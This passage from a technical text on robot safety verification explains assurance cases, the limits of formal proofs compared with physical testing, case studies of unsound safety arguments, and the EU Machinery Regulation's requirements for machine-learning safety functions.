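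The rover, the aircraft and the cart with its arms do not rely on neural networks in these examples. Any of the four approaches could incorporate a network through a proved bound, such as the 0.085 bound on the imaginary brake. The rest of the proof would then use this bound instead of the network's weights.

### The assurance case

Besides proofs, a regulator needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. According to Yan and colleagues, safety standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and the British defence standard 00-55 commonly require one. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in which the main claim is at the top, a stated strategy divides it into smaller claims, and evidence supports the lowest claims. The diagram also records assumptions and context.

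In a 2026 method for RoboChart models, a claim such as "requirement R1 is implemented" is supported by a narrower claim, for example that model checking has verified R1. For the braking robot, the engineer could use one of the method's sentence templates to require *stop* within one time unit of *obstacle*. The software runs the matching check and attaches the result to the claim. It also records failures, so the assurance case shows which claims currently lack support.

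Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues estimate that writing an assertion by hand takes 3 to 10 minutes and updating the assurance case another 1 to 2, so the method saves little time at first. It helps more when the model changes, because the software can repeat every check and replace the old evidence.

A safety argument can be unsound even when the results at the bottom of its tree are true. In one case study, a battery-powered mail robot serves eight offices, and PRISM verified that the probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each office. But if the probability were 0.125 at each of the eight offices, the robot would be certain to run out of power somewhere, and all eight checks would still pass. Another claim requires only that the robot has at least one path on which it doesn't get stuck. Together, these results don't establish the main claim that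 the robot delivers the mail.

Another case study is a high-voltage painting robot, where a spark could start a fire. When its 24 V supply is switched off, the controller must set the requested voltage to zero. As with the dead man's handle, FDR checks this in the traces model, so a controller that froze would also pass. The requirements listed for this robot don't include freedom from deadlock, but an engineer could easily add it, because Yan and colleagues have a template for that property and use it for other robots.

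None of their requirement types covers continuous motion. The claim that the braking robot stops within 0.95 m would need evidence from another tool, and someone would have to connect that evidence to the assurance case separately.

### Claims that stay with testing

For the braking robot, the lower part of an assurance case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| *stop* follows *obstacle* within 0.2 s in the software model | Timed refinement check |
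| The software never deadlocks | Model checking or theorem proving, with *halted* as an assumption |
| The network's output is within 0.085 of full braking | Solver queries and a conformance theorem |
| These bounds keep the stopping distance below 1 m | Proof from the equations of motion |
| The real computer and brakes add no more than 0.027 s of delay | Timing measurements |
| Full braking slows the robot at 4 m/s² or more | Brake tests with worn parts and a full load |
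| The sensor reports every obstacle at least 1 m away | Tests with varied obstacles and lighting |

The last three claims are about physical objects, so they need tests. This includes the claim about a camera network's accuracy, even if a perception contract states what that accuracy should be.

The tests limit the strength of the whole argument. If the sensor reports all of 1,000 test obstacles in time, we can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, as with the 1,000 crash-free runs on the highway. The proofs about the software and the motion cannot improve on that figure because they assume that the sensor worked.

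Luckcuck and colleagues likewise say their code review of the localisation node might not satisfy a regulator. They suggest tests on a physical rover, in which its position estimate must settle within a set time.

### European rules for learned safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to take part in the conformity assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and of machinery with such systems built in. The manufacturer therefore can't self-certify the learned safety function.

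The regulation also sets design requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions, which has to be kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The movement-space requirement is a physical-dynamics property, while the requirement to record decisions concerns the software's events. The regulation doesn't require a formal proof of either. Its wording applies more clearly to a system that keeps learning during operation than to a network like the Segway's, whose weights stay fixed after training.
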